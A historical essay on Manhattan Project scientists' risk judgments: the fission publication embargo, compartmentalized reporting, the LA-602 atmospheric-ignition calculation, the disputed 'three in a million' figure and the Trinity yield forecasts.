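# How scientists in secret weapons projects judged and reported danger, and what this means for AI company staff

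## The secret bomb projects and the records they left

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme, with British and Canadian help, that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. The United States Army ran it and civilian scientists supplied the physics and chemistry. At its peak it employed over 125,000 people, and because turnover was high, some 500,000 Americans worked on it at some point, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein in *The Manhattan Project*. Most did not know what they were making. Some of those who did know formed views about how dangerous the work was, and a few tried to get those views to officials and later to the public, though hardly anyone outside the project could check them.

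That is one reason people who worry about newer technologies keep returning to the story. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, used it as a reference case for artificial intelligence and other fields. He warned that the differences are large, because the bomb's makers were building a weapon just before or during a total war.

### Fission and the road to August 1945

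When a neutron (an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei) strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split in two, a process called fission. Fission releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If, on average, more than one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the number of fissions multiplies at every step in a growing chain reaction. If the number doubles each time, about eighty steps take a single fission to 10^24, roughly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium. A reactor keeps the rate of fission steady, while a bomb lets it grow. The only form of natural uranium that works in a bomb is uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 per cent of the metal, and separating it took more than half of the project's budget. Reactors offered a second route because they turn the common form, uranium-238, into another element, plutonium, which also works in a bomb.

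- December 1938: Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Germany, discover fission.
- March 1939: Teams in New York and Paris find that fission releases neutrons.
- October 1939: A letter signed by Albert Einstein reaches President Franklin Roosevelt, who appoints a small Uranium Committee.
- June 1940: Roosevelt puts the committee under Vannevar Bush, the head of a new agency for military research.
- Summer 1941: British scientists, further ahead in theory, persuade leading Americans that a bomb is feasible.
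- September 1942: General Leslie Groves of the Army takes charge.
- December 1942: The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago (the Met Lab) runs the first reactor.
- Spring 1943: Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed and assembled the bombs, starts work under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.
- 8 May 1945: Germany surrenders.
- 16 July 1945: Los Alamos tests a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert.
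- 6 and 9 August 1945: American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

According to Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million on its secret bomb work up to late 1942, and more than a hundred times as much over the next three years.

### The attempt to keep fission out of print

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had the idea of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that would sustain one. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used private papers to reconstruct what Szilard did next. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. By 1935 he was urging physicists in Britain to share dangerous results only among laboratories in a few friendly countries. They responded without enthusiasm. The mechanisms he was then considering were unworkable, and some suspected that he wanted money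 from the patent.

When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard took the same proposal to Enrico Fermi, a refugee from Fascist Italy and the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied "Nuts!" because he thought fission was unlikely to release enough neutrons. The two men had the same evidence but disagreed about how to act on a danger whose probability nobody yet knew. Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

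On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was doing similar research, that physicists might have to stop publishing and that a cable would follow if they agreed to. No cable came, and Fermi did not mention secrecy when he wrote to Joliot two days later. The French published their finding that fission releases neutrons just as the Columbia group reached the same result. Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but German troops had marched into Prague, and after a long argument he agreed to go along with the majority. He asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold the Columbia papers.

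For a couple of weeks the scheme nearly worked. The plan was for physicists to submit papers to journals as usual, to establish the date of discovery, and for the journals to delay printing them while manuscripts circulated among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. British physicists and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr promised support, though Bohr doubted that a bomb was possible or that secrecy could hold. The French refused in early April. Joliot believed in open science, and his team needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. They also thought the proposal was a private venture by two refugees, and a news agency had wrongly reported that an American laboratory had already announced their result. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true value is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted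 their governments.

The embargo took hold in 1940, with no government official involved. Szilard held back a paper of his own on reactors. With some help, he also stopped two others, by Fermi and by Louis Turner of Princeton. Fermi's paper reported that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good material for reactors, and Turner's pointed the way to plutonium. In June the *Physical Review* printed a Berkeley paper on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his place on a National Research Council committee to write to the journal editors, who agreed to send him any paper on fission. A few colleagues would judge each paper, and any they held back would appear later with its original date.

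Scientists accepted the plan in large part because France had fallen. Ernest Lawrence, who headed the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier. Breit had also removed two of the obstacles of 1939 by letting authors keep their claim to priority and by making the request through a recognised committee.

It is hard to establish whether publishing the carbon figure would have changed the war. Weart thinks it might conceivably have, because German physicists measured carbon wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Ord points out that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite, a form of carbon, in the same American journal in 1940, and it seems to have gone unnoticed in the countries that needed it. Wellerstein adds that the German army declined in 1942 to build a bomb because of the cost and time,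 though he allows that a working reactor might have changed that decision.

### Who reported to whom

Once the Army was in charge, the only proper way for a scientist to raise a worry was through the group leader to the laboratory director, who was Arthur Compton at the Met Lab and Oppenheimer at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer answered to Groves. Compton dealt mostly with Groves's deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who also ran Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that separated uranium. Groves answered to a Military Policy Committee made up of Bush, a general and an admiral. James Conant, the president of Harvard, was Bush's alternate. The committee's superiors were Army chief of staff George Marshall, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the president.

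Little information passed along the upper part of this chain. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, a transcript of talks with the writer Stephane Groueff, Groves recalled meeting Roosevelt once and sending up about four written reports in the whole war. He had almost no dealings with Stimson until the autumn of 1944. Bush kept the president informed. Groves thought Marshall was mistaken not to demand reports, and said he would have done so in Marshall's place. So a warning that neither Bush nor Groves cared to pass on had little chance of reaching Roosevelt through official channels, and the scientists who tried to reach him in 1944 and 1945 went through friends.

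### Which sites knew what

Groves called compartmentalization, the rule that each worker learns only what his or her own task requires, "the very heart of security". According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, his officers gave people information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much as they needed. Officers also classified documents by level of secrecy, which limited who could read them, and replaced revealing words with codes, so that plutonium became "94" and Los Alamos became "Site Y".

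Scientists at Los Alamos knew the most about the project. Oppenheimer insisted on a weekly colloquium where they could discuss the whole problem, and Groves gave in on the condition that technicians were kept out. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* records that Groves still barred the colloquium from discussing production schedules and engineering details at the Met Lab and Oak Ridge, even though Los Alamos needed them.

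Scientists at the Met Lab in Chicago knew what the plutonium was for. But in June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on a list of what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other, and it excluded weapons and timetables. The Chicago scientists who later argued over the use of the bomb therefore had no official access to its design or schedule, although Szilard said that "significant matters gradually leak through anyway". Communication was limited within the laboratory too. Byers (2002) relates in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that John Simpson, a young physicist there, had no idea that senior colleagues were already discussing the bomb's consequences, and that the Army ordered the younger staff to meet only in twos and threes.

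At Oak Ridge and at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, most workers did not know what their own building produced. Officials gave operators at Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant a plausible but false explanation. Stimson and Bush briefed seven congressional leaders in 1944, and the rest of Congress approved the money without knowing what it was for. According to Wellerstein in *Documents from Restricted Data*, project leaders reasoned that Germany probably could not stop the project even if it learned of it, but that Congress could. Harry Truman got his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

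Censors began reading the mail at Los Alamos in December 1943. Residents handed in their letters unsealed and could not mention their work, their colleagues' names or professions, the number of people there, or any location more specific than "New Mexico". The security office also listened in on some long-distance calls. In June 1943, the Office of Censorship had asked editors and broadcasters across the country not to mention atomic energy, uranium and a list of related words, and most complied.

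Information still leaked despite these measures. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) takes its count of leak investigations from the Army's history. Two scientists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, spied for the Soviet Union. Szilard blamed compartmentalization for delaying the bomb by eighteen months, while Groves believed it made people work faster. James Franck, a Nobel laureate at the Met Lab, conceded after the war that the officers had to be unrelenting, but said the policy had exacted a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time.

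### Four kinds of danger

The scientists made judgments about four different dangers, and their training helped them more with some than with others.

The most purely physical danger was an accident in the test itself. The explosion might set off a further reaction, in the extreme case in the air, and the scientists could address that risk by calculation. Harm from blast and radiation, to people near the test or in a target city, was also largely within their expertise, although they had no nuclear explosion to measure before July 1945. Oppenheimer sent Groves's office a memorandum on radiation hazards and precautions in May 1945.

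Fear of a German bomb launched the project. It was strongest among refugees from Hitler, some of whom had known the German physicists personally, and Wellerstein considers it authentic. But judging the danger required intelligence, and the United States had little that was reliable until late in the war, according to the notes to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. An American mission then found that the German effort had never left the laboratory stage and had foundered by mid-1942, before Groves was appointed.

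As Germany weakened, many of the scientists began to fear a postwar arms race instead. Byers dates this change to 1943 and 1944 and finds it strongest in Chicago, where the main technical problems had been solved and people had time to think, while Los Alamos was still racing to finish. Bohr wrote a memorandum on the subject in July 1944. Bush and Conant warned Stimson that September that the American and British monopoly would not last, and a Met Lab committee under Franck made the same argument in June 1945. The scientists knew from physics that other countries could build the bomb, but they could not use physics to predict what governments would do about it.

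Someone who judges one of these dangers correctly may still be wrong about the next. Szilard's fear of an arms race proved right, but he also feared a German bomb, which Germany never came close to building.

### What survives, and how far to trust it

Most of the evidence comes from government files. The main sets are the Army's Manhattan Project records, the papers of Bush and Conant, and Stimson's diary. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) reproduces many of the key documents from 1945. Officials released these files in stages. The security volume of the Army's official history did not come out until 2014, and the wartime history by Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory carries a notice that security rules required deletions.

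Much was never written down. Groves told Groueff in another of the interviews, "There is nothing in writing," because anything on paper "became a security hazard". He also wrote up the Military Policy Committee's minutes himself. If the files contain no warning to Groves on some point, that is only weak evidence that nobody gave him one.

Many private letters exist, but their writers knew that a censor would read them, so a cheerful letter from Los Alamos in 1944 is weak evidence of what its author feared. The Nuclear Museum's *Mail Censorship* (2018) notes that censorship at Oak Ridge and Hanford is less well documented than at Los Alamos.

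The first public history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), appeared three days after Nagasaki. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote it for the Army, partly to mark out what scientists could now say in public, and he left out some of the most sensitive technical matter. The book is careful but can mislead. Smyth attributed the French refusal of 1939 to one letter in the *Physical Review*, but the cables that Weart found show a news agency's error and several other motives. Wellerstein notes a broader slant in official accounts, which sometimes stressed continuity with the early research because fear of the Nazis was easier to defend than what came later.

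Memoirs and interviews fill some of these gaps, but nearly all of them date from after Hiroshima, when the people giving them knew how the projects had turned out and had reputations to protect. Groves spoke to Groueff about twenty years after the events. Szilard remembered seeing a telegram in January 1939 which said that Joliot's experiments were secret, and he took it to mean work on fission. Weart established that the visitor who supposedly knew of this work left Paris before Joliot had begun it. Szilard's guess about the French soon proved right anyway, and coincidences like this make a faulty memory hard to catch.

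## The calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Edward Teller, a Hungarian physicist, first raised the fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the air in July 1942 at Berkeley, where Oppenheimer and a small group of theorists were working out how a bomb would behave. The group included Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski, Robert Serber and Felix Bloch, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Teller was especially interested in fusion, in which light nuclei join together and release energy. Fermi had suggested in 1941 that a fission explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. A weapon built that way, later called the hydrogen bomb, could be far more powerful than a fission bomb. Teller then asked whether a bomb could also start fusion in the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei also release energy when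 they fuse, so if each layer of air heated the next one enough to continue the reaction, it might never stop.

Oppenheimer took a train east to tell Compton about the possible danger, and Compton drove him to a lakeside holiday home in Michigan. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), which relies on Compton's memoir, reports that the two men concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air was safe. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem at Berkeley. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by the journalist Horgan, includes the transcript of a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Bethe said that Teller soon agreed, as did Oppenheimer when he returned from Michigan.

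At Los Alamos, Teller asked Konopinski to study the problem more fully. The two apparently wrote an internal report in 1943, which remains unpublished. People now read a later version, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Los Alamos report LA-602), by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the first test, and may not exactly follow the reasoning that the physicists relied on before that test.

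### Energy gained and energy lost

A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared these rates of gain and loss across a range of temperatures. Where they were unsure of a number, they chose one that made the danger look worse.

They began with the gain. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and break up into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), about a tenth of the energy of one fission. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei do this. The three physicists therefore assumed that the nuclei react every time they touch, which gives each nucleus a target area, or cross-section, of about 2 × 10^-24 square centimetres. The energy that fusion supplies each second, per nitrogen nucleus, is then

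gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (about 4 × 10^19), σ is the cross-section and v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The brackets mean an average over all the speeds at a given temperature, and the half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. Physicists often state such temperatures in MeV, and 1 MeV is about 11.6 billion degrees. With the assumed cross-section, the gain is 0.42√T MeV per microsecond at a temperature of T MeV, or about 1.3 MeV per microsecond at 10 MeV.

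The heated air loses energy through its electrons. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to the surrounding electrons, and these fast electrons give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. The electrons stay cooler than the nuclei because they radiate so readily. For each temperature of the nuclei, the physicists found the electron temperature at which the electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it, which gave them the rate of loss.

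The scientists called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the safety factor. If it is 2, a region of air radiates two units of energy for every unit that fusion supplies. The region cools, its nuclei fuse less often, and the reaction dies out. The reaction could spread only if the ratio fell below 1.

In a real fireball, the ratio of energy lost through radiation to energy gained from fusion is far above 1. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other electrically and need about 8.5 MeV to touch. A bomb heats the air to a few million degrees, according to Wiescher and Langanke. At that temperature the average nucleus has less than a thousandth of an MeV, so almost none fuse. The ratio falls as the air gets hotter, which LA-602 calls the "only disquieting feature" of its result. Its lowest calculated value is about 1.6, at a temperature just above 10 MeV, or more than a hundred billion degrees.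 Fusion would then supply about 1.3 MeV per microsecond and radiation would remove about 2.

The ratio of 1.6 is less thin than it sounds. A gain 60 per cent larger would cancel it, but the physicists had already exaggerated the gain. Experimenters had measured related reactions, of nitrogen with neutrons and with helium nuclei, and even the peak cross-sections were about a sixteenth of the one the physicists assumed for two nitrogen nuclei. The physicists also considered hydrogen, in case an explosion raised clouds of steam over the ocean, and found that it could not add much.

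The bombs the physicists had in mind also could not have heated enough air to 10 MeV. The particles that fusion produces travel tens of metres through air before they lose their energy, so a small hot region would lose them to its surroundings. The physicists calculated that a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius would have to reach 10 MeV. Heating that much air would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, even if all the energy went into the air, and they thought at most 1 per cent would. The bomb tested in July 1945 contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

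Even with a bomb of that size, the reaction would have lost energy in another way. X-rays leaving a large volume of hot air collide with electrons and on average carry off extra energy from them. This is a form of Compton scattering, named after the same Arthur Compton whom Oppenheimer had gone to see. The physicists estimated that it would stop the reaction within a few hundred metres.

Their final paragraphs are more cautious than the calculation might suggest. They allowed a "distant probability" that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself. They warned that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause catastrophic shock and radioactive contamination worldwide. They concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, but that further work was "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory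 experimental basis. The Army's classified history of the project gave essentially the same results but stated the conclusion more firmly, calling the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere "assured by science and common sense".

The further work was done. Gregory Breit, who had organised the censorship of fission papers in 1940, reviewed the question in 1952. Oak Ridge built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the measurements showed that LA-602 had overstated this. Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who made the measurements, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly what the data were for.

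Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, repeated the analysis by computer in 1975. Its director called ignition "completely impossible" in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). His staff had simulated an explosion of 375 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), more than seven times as powerful as the largest bomb ever tested. They set the nitrogen cross-section at five times the value that LA-602 had treated as a maximum, and the reactions in the air still stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy. They also simulated a sea of pure heavy water, which is far easier to ignite than real seawater, and it did not sustain a reaction either.

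### "Three in a million"

The best-known figure, three in a million, does not appear in LA-602. It comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Compton for *American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement. According to Kent (2003), *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Buck reported that Compton had decided not to proceed if the chance of global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Three in a million was therefore Compton's limit of acceptable risk, and Buck did not give the estimate itself. Retellings often merge the two. Horgan's article has "one in three million", which is nine times smaller. Some researchers have proposed a "Compton constant", named after him, as a measure of the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

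Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability of catastrophe and nothing from which anyone could derive one. A safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of two energy rates. To turn it into a probability, someone would have to estimate the chance that the cross-sections were wrong by a given amount and the chance that the physicists had overlooked a reaction or a way of burning. The second estimate is harder, and it would have to include the "distant probability". No surviving document shows anyone attempting either estimate.

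Bethe rejected the number for the rest of his life, but his explanations of it varied. In 1975 H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist, revived Buck's interview in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article warning of an "ultimate catastrophe". Bethe replied in the same magazine in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of a bomb igniting the atmosphere. In his 1991 interview with Horgan, Bethe blamed Compton instead. He said that Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's better ones, and that the idea "was still spooking in his mind". When Kent asked through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large".

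We may never know whether the number came from Compton or from a misunderstanding. Kent thinks it natural to infer that Compton did say it, because as far as Kent knew, Compton never corrected Buck's account and had every reason to if it was wrong. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since Compton lived only about three years after the article appeared. Ord also quotes Compton recalling that he thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than "to run a chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind". Someone who held to that literally would not have accepted a chance of three in a million. Either way, the figure is poor evidence of what the calculations showed.

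If Compton did apply that limit, it was high. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Johnson (2016) points out in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that American regulators often step in when a private company's activity carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Kent calculated that a limit consistent with ordinary radiation safety policy would be about 10^-15 a year, even if future lives counted for nothing. Wartime might justify a higher limit, especially for people who thought Germany was close to a bomb, but nobody appears to have made that argument in full at the time.

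### Who checked the answer

The physicists were right, and not just by luck. The person who raised the alarm was also the keenest advocate of the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer took the question to Compton instead of dismissing it, and several capable people then worked on it using assumptions that tended to overstate the danger. Ord gives them credit for this and thinks some scientific teams would have dismissed the concern. Johnson's summary, that they "wagered it would not and threw the switch", leaves out three years of work.

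But the world's survival is weak evidence that the scientists had judged the risk well. If the true chance of disaster had been one in a hundred, the test would very probably have ended the same way. The physics supports their judgment, especially the later measurements and recalculations, which came too late to affect the decision.

The people involved were also less united than Bethe's recollections suggest. Bethe told Horgan that the possibility did not cross his mind at the test, where he worried only about a component he had helped to design. Fermi offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe took as a joke to relieve the tension. Conant saw the flash last longer than expected and thought for an instant that the atmosphere had ignited, which he recalled people joking about a few minutes before. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest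 possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air, but that the risks had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb and had a reason to draw that contrast, but his statement is still odd if everyone had already ruled out the danger.

Ord mainly criticizes the conditions in which the scientists checked the calculation. Secrecy ruled out external review, and the scientists were open to motivated thinking because they wanted the bomb to work. He also doubts that a few scientists in one country had any right to settle the question for everyone else. As evidence that such people could make large mistakes, he cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted energy because its designers had misjudged one of the ingredients. The comparison is a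 fair warning about overlooked reactions, but it applies less well to 1945. A threefold error in the gain would have eliminated the safety factor at 10 MeV, but the air around the first bomb was tens of thousands of times cooler. At that temperature, the calculation would have had to be wrong by many orders of magnitude for the air to ignite.

Outsiders got their first chance to comment after the war. By early 1946 the Navy was planning tests at sea, and Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who specialised in high pressures, wrote to Bethe that he feared an underwater explosion might ignite the ocean. Bridgman admitted to knowing little nuclear physics, but he objected to the reasoning. To an outsider, he wrote, an argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak, and the public might turn against science if it learned that the case for safety was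 flimsy. The letter reached Groves, but it is unclear whether it changed anything. That same month Bethe (1946) published an explanation for general readers in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, conceding that the concern was "very well taken". LA-602 stayed secret until February 1973, according to the date in Batzel's letter. The Livermore analysis came out in *Physical Review* in 1979, thirty-four years after the Trinity test.

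A later case suggests how earlier publication might have helped. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory asked four physicists whether its new particle collider could produce a form of matter that would consume the Earth. They thought the theoretical arguments against it were convincing, but they also used the Moon's survival to calculate upper bounds on the risk. They described one bound, of about one in ten thousand, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent pointed out that such a bound was not comforting when the possible harm was the destruction of the Earth, and they removed the phrase. The physics was sound, as it had been in 1945, but the physicists had misjudged how much risk was acceptable. Kent could catch the mistake because the paper was public.

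Wartime secrecy made that kind of review impossible, but other checks were possible. Ord suggests a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, or a second group of physicists to work through the problem separately and see whether they reached the same answer for the same reasons. The project had enough cleared physicists for either. It could also have sent the calculations to Compton, who had been worrying about the question since 1942 and, if Bethe remembered correctly, never saw them.

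## Forecasts that can be compared with what happened

The bomb's makers forecast some things that could later be checked, such as how large the first explosion would be and when another country would have a bomb. Some of these forecasts appear in documents from the time, and others only in later recollections. No later event could show whether three in a million was the right estimate of the chance of igniting the atmosphere.

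### Fermi's ten per cent

In early 1939, Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, told Szilard that Fermi had said "Nuts!", and the two went to Fermi's office to ask what he meant. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of fission releasing neutrons, and so of a chain reaction. Rabi asked how remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi objected that this was hardly remote "if it means that we may die of it", and said he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying of pneumonia.

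On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon, and the Met Lab had a working reactor less than four years later. This single case doesn't show that ten per cent was a bad estimate, since things with a one-in-ten chance do sometimes happen. It is also unclear whether Fermi's estimate covered only the neutrons or the chain reaction as well. He took the possibility seriously enough to set up his own experiment to look for the neutrons, but he and Rabi disagreed about how to respond to a ten per cent chance of disaster.

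The story needs some caution because it comes from tapes that Szilard's wife made around 1960, about twenty-one years after the conversation, and Fermi had died in 1954. It makes Szilard look farsighted, but the rest of his memoir shows a more mixed record. In 1934 he thought beryllium might sustain a chain reaction, because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. On 21 December 1938, just as Hahn and Strassmann were discovering fission, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his chain-reaction patent because he could not make the process work. He reinstated it five weeks later. In the spring of 1939 he and Fermi both believed that uranium and ordinary water would sustain a chain reaction, until a visiting physicist, George Placzek, explained why they would not.

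Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power is much better documented. He told a British scientific meeting in September 1933 that expectations of atomic power were "the merest moonshine", and *Nature* printed a summary within the week. Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and had his idea of a chain reaction while thinking it over.

### The size of the first explosion

The yield of a bomb is the energy it releases, stated as the weight of TNT that would release the same. For the plutonium in the bomb tested at the Trinity site in July 1945, Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, give the relation

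yield = mass of plutonium × fraction that splits × 18.2 kilotons per kilogram

Six kilograms of plutonium would have released as much energy as about 109,000 tons of TNT, or 109 kilotons, if every nucleus had split. A bomb blows itself apart long before that, so the physicists had to forecast what fraction would split first. According to *Foreword* (Chadwick, 2021), Bethe and Richard Feynman had derived a formula for that fraction. But the result depended on how well a surrounding shell of explosives would squeeze the plutonium, and nobody had yet set off such a shell around a plutonium core.

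The laboratory's plans erred toward a low yield, which was the less safe direction. *Los Alamos*, the laboratory's own popular history from around 1970, records that the staff planned the test for yields between 100 and 10,000 tons and made safety provisions for up to 20,000. On 10 July, six days before the test, they put the most probable yield at 4,000 tons.

Scientists also ran a betting pool on the bomb's yield, at a dollar each. Teller chose 45,000 tons, Bethe chose 8,000, and Rabi won with 18,000. George Kistiakowsky, the chemist in charge of the explosives, recalled in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* that he bet on about 1,000. He trusted his explosives but had "absolutely no confidence" in the physicists' calculations, while the physicists doubted the explosives. According to the laboratory's history, Oppenheimer "reputedly" picked 200 tons, but Science Musings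 (1992), which follows the historian Richard Rhodes, gives 300. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) reports that Norman Ramsey, another physicist, "supposedly" bet on zero.

These bets are poor evidence of what people believed. Rabi's was the most accurate forecast in the pool, and two accounts both attribute it to betting strategy. According to the laboratory's history, he took a high number only because others had already taken the low ones. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (Hatfield, 2022) says he picked the middle of the widest gap between the other bets, which fits the numbers, since in terms of ratios 18,000 is almost midway between Bethe's bet and Teller's.

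Oppenheimer also made a side bet with Kistiakowsky, staking ten dollars against a month of Kistiakowsky's salary that the bomb would not work. Carr reports that Kistiakowsky proposed the wager to reassure Oppenheimer after a trial of the explosives had gone badly. Kistiakowsky put his own stake at six or seven hundred dollars. At those odds, Oppenheimer would have broken even on average if the chance of failure was about 1.5 per cent, so the bet is weak evidence of pessimism, though writers often cite it as a sign of that.

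The explosion was far larger than most of them expected. Fermi dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed and estimated the yield at 10,000 tons of TNT from how far they moved. Radiochemists then put the yield at about 18,000 tons, and the Department of Energy later adopted a figure of 21,000. OSTI's *The Trinity Test* describes that figure as four times what most people at Los Alamos had predicted.

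Even this figure has since changed. The radiochemists had compared the plutonium left in the debris with the fragments that fission produces, but the most useful fragments, of zirconium, decay within months, so nobody could repeat the measurement. Selby and colleagues instead dissolved thirteen samples of trinitite, the glass that formed from melted desert sand, and measured the stable molybdenum that the zirconium had turned into. Their result was 24,800 tons, give or take 2,000.

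Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, used a simpler method on four samples and got 9,100 tons, with an uncertainty of about half that. They attribute this figure to the plutonium core alone, since fission in the surrounding uranium supplied nearly a third of the total, and they accept 21,000 tons for the whole bomb. Rabi still wins on either total. The yield also exceeded the 20,000 tons the safety planners had allowed for.

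The Met Lab scientists, who had no official access to the bomb's design, were less accurate. In June 1945, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that "ten years hence" a bomb containing perhaps 20 kilograms of material might equal 20,000 tons of TNT. Los Alamos matched that yield five weeks later with less than a third of the material.

### The reaction missing from Castle Bravo

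On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of five or six megatons, but the yield was fifteen, and fallout reached inhabited islands.

The fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. Lithium has two natural forms. When a neutron strikes the lighter one, lithium-6, the nucleus breaks into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The designers had raised the share of lithium-6 to about 40 per cent. They assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would at most absorb neutrons and contribute nothing further in the time available. But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The lithium-7 therefore produced more tritium for fusion, and the additional neutrons caused more fission in the bomb's uranium.

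The reaction was not in the calculation, so more careful arithmetic would not have caught the error. Hatfield, an astrophysicist, notes that scientists' stated uncertainties usually depend on their model being right. He tried two statistical methods that allow for the model being wrong. They typically doubled the main uncertainty, and they raised the probability of extreme results by many orders of magnitude. He also recommends checking a prediction against one made by a quite different method, which is close to what Ord wanted for the atmosphere calculation.

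Overlooked physics can also make a forecast too high. Before Livermore built its large fusion laser, the National Ignition Facility, physicists predicted that about one megajoule of laser light would be enough to make the fuel release more energy than the laser delivered. The finished laser delivered about two megajoules but did not reach that goal until December 2022, after more than a decade of work.

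### The German bomb

In the summer of 1939 Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner worried that Germany would buy the large stocks of uranium that Belgium controlled in the Congo. They first went to see Einstein because he knew the Belgian queen, and that visit led to the letter to Roosevelt.

By 1943 the fear had become more specific. That August, Bethe and Teller warned Oppenheimer in a memorandum that Germany might have enough material for a large number of bombs by the end of the year. They cited newspaper and intelligence reports of a new German weapon.

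An American mission called Alsos, which followed the Allied armies across Europe, settled the matter. In November 1944 it captured papers in Strasbourg that convinced its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near one. The following April it found the Germans' last experimental reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction. The news evidently did not reach everyone who had feared a German bomb. Franck and colleagues wrote in June 1945 that they had lived in "constant apprehension" about German work until the last day of the war in Europe.

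Germany turned down a large bomb project in June 1942 partly because Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, could not guarantee that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. According to *The Tragedy of the Einstein Letter and the Gaither Report*, an essay on mistaken arms races, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists also expected a bomb to take three or four years, and other weapons needed the materials and workers.

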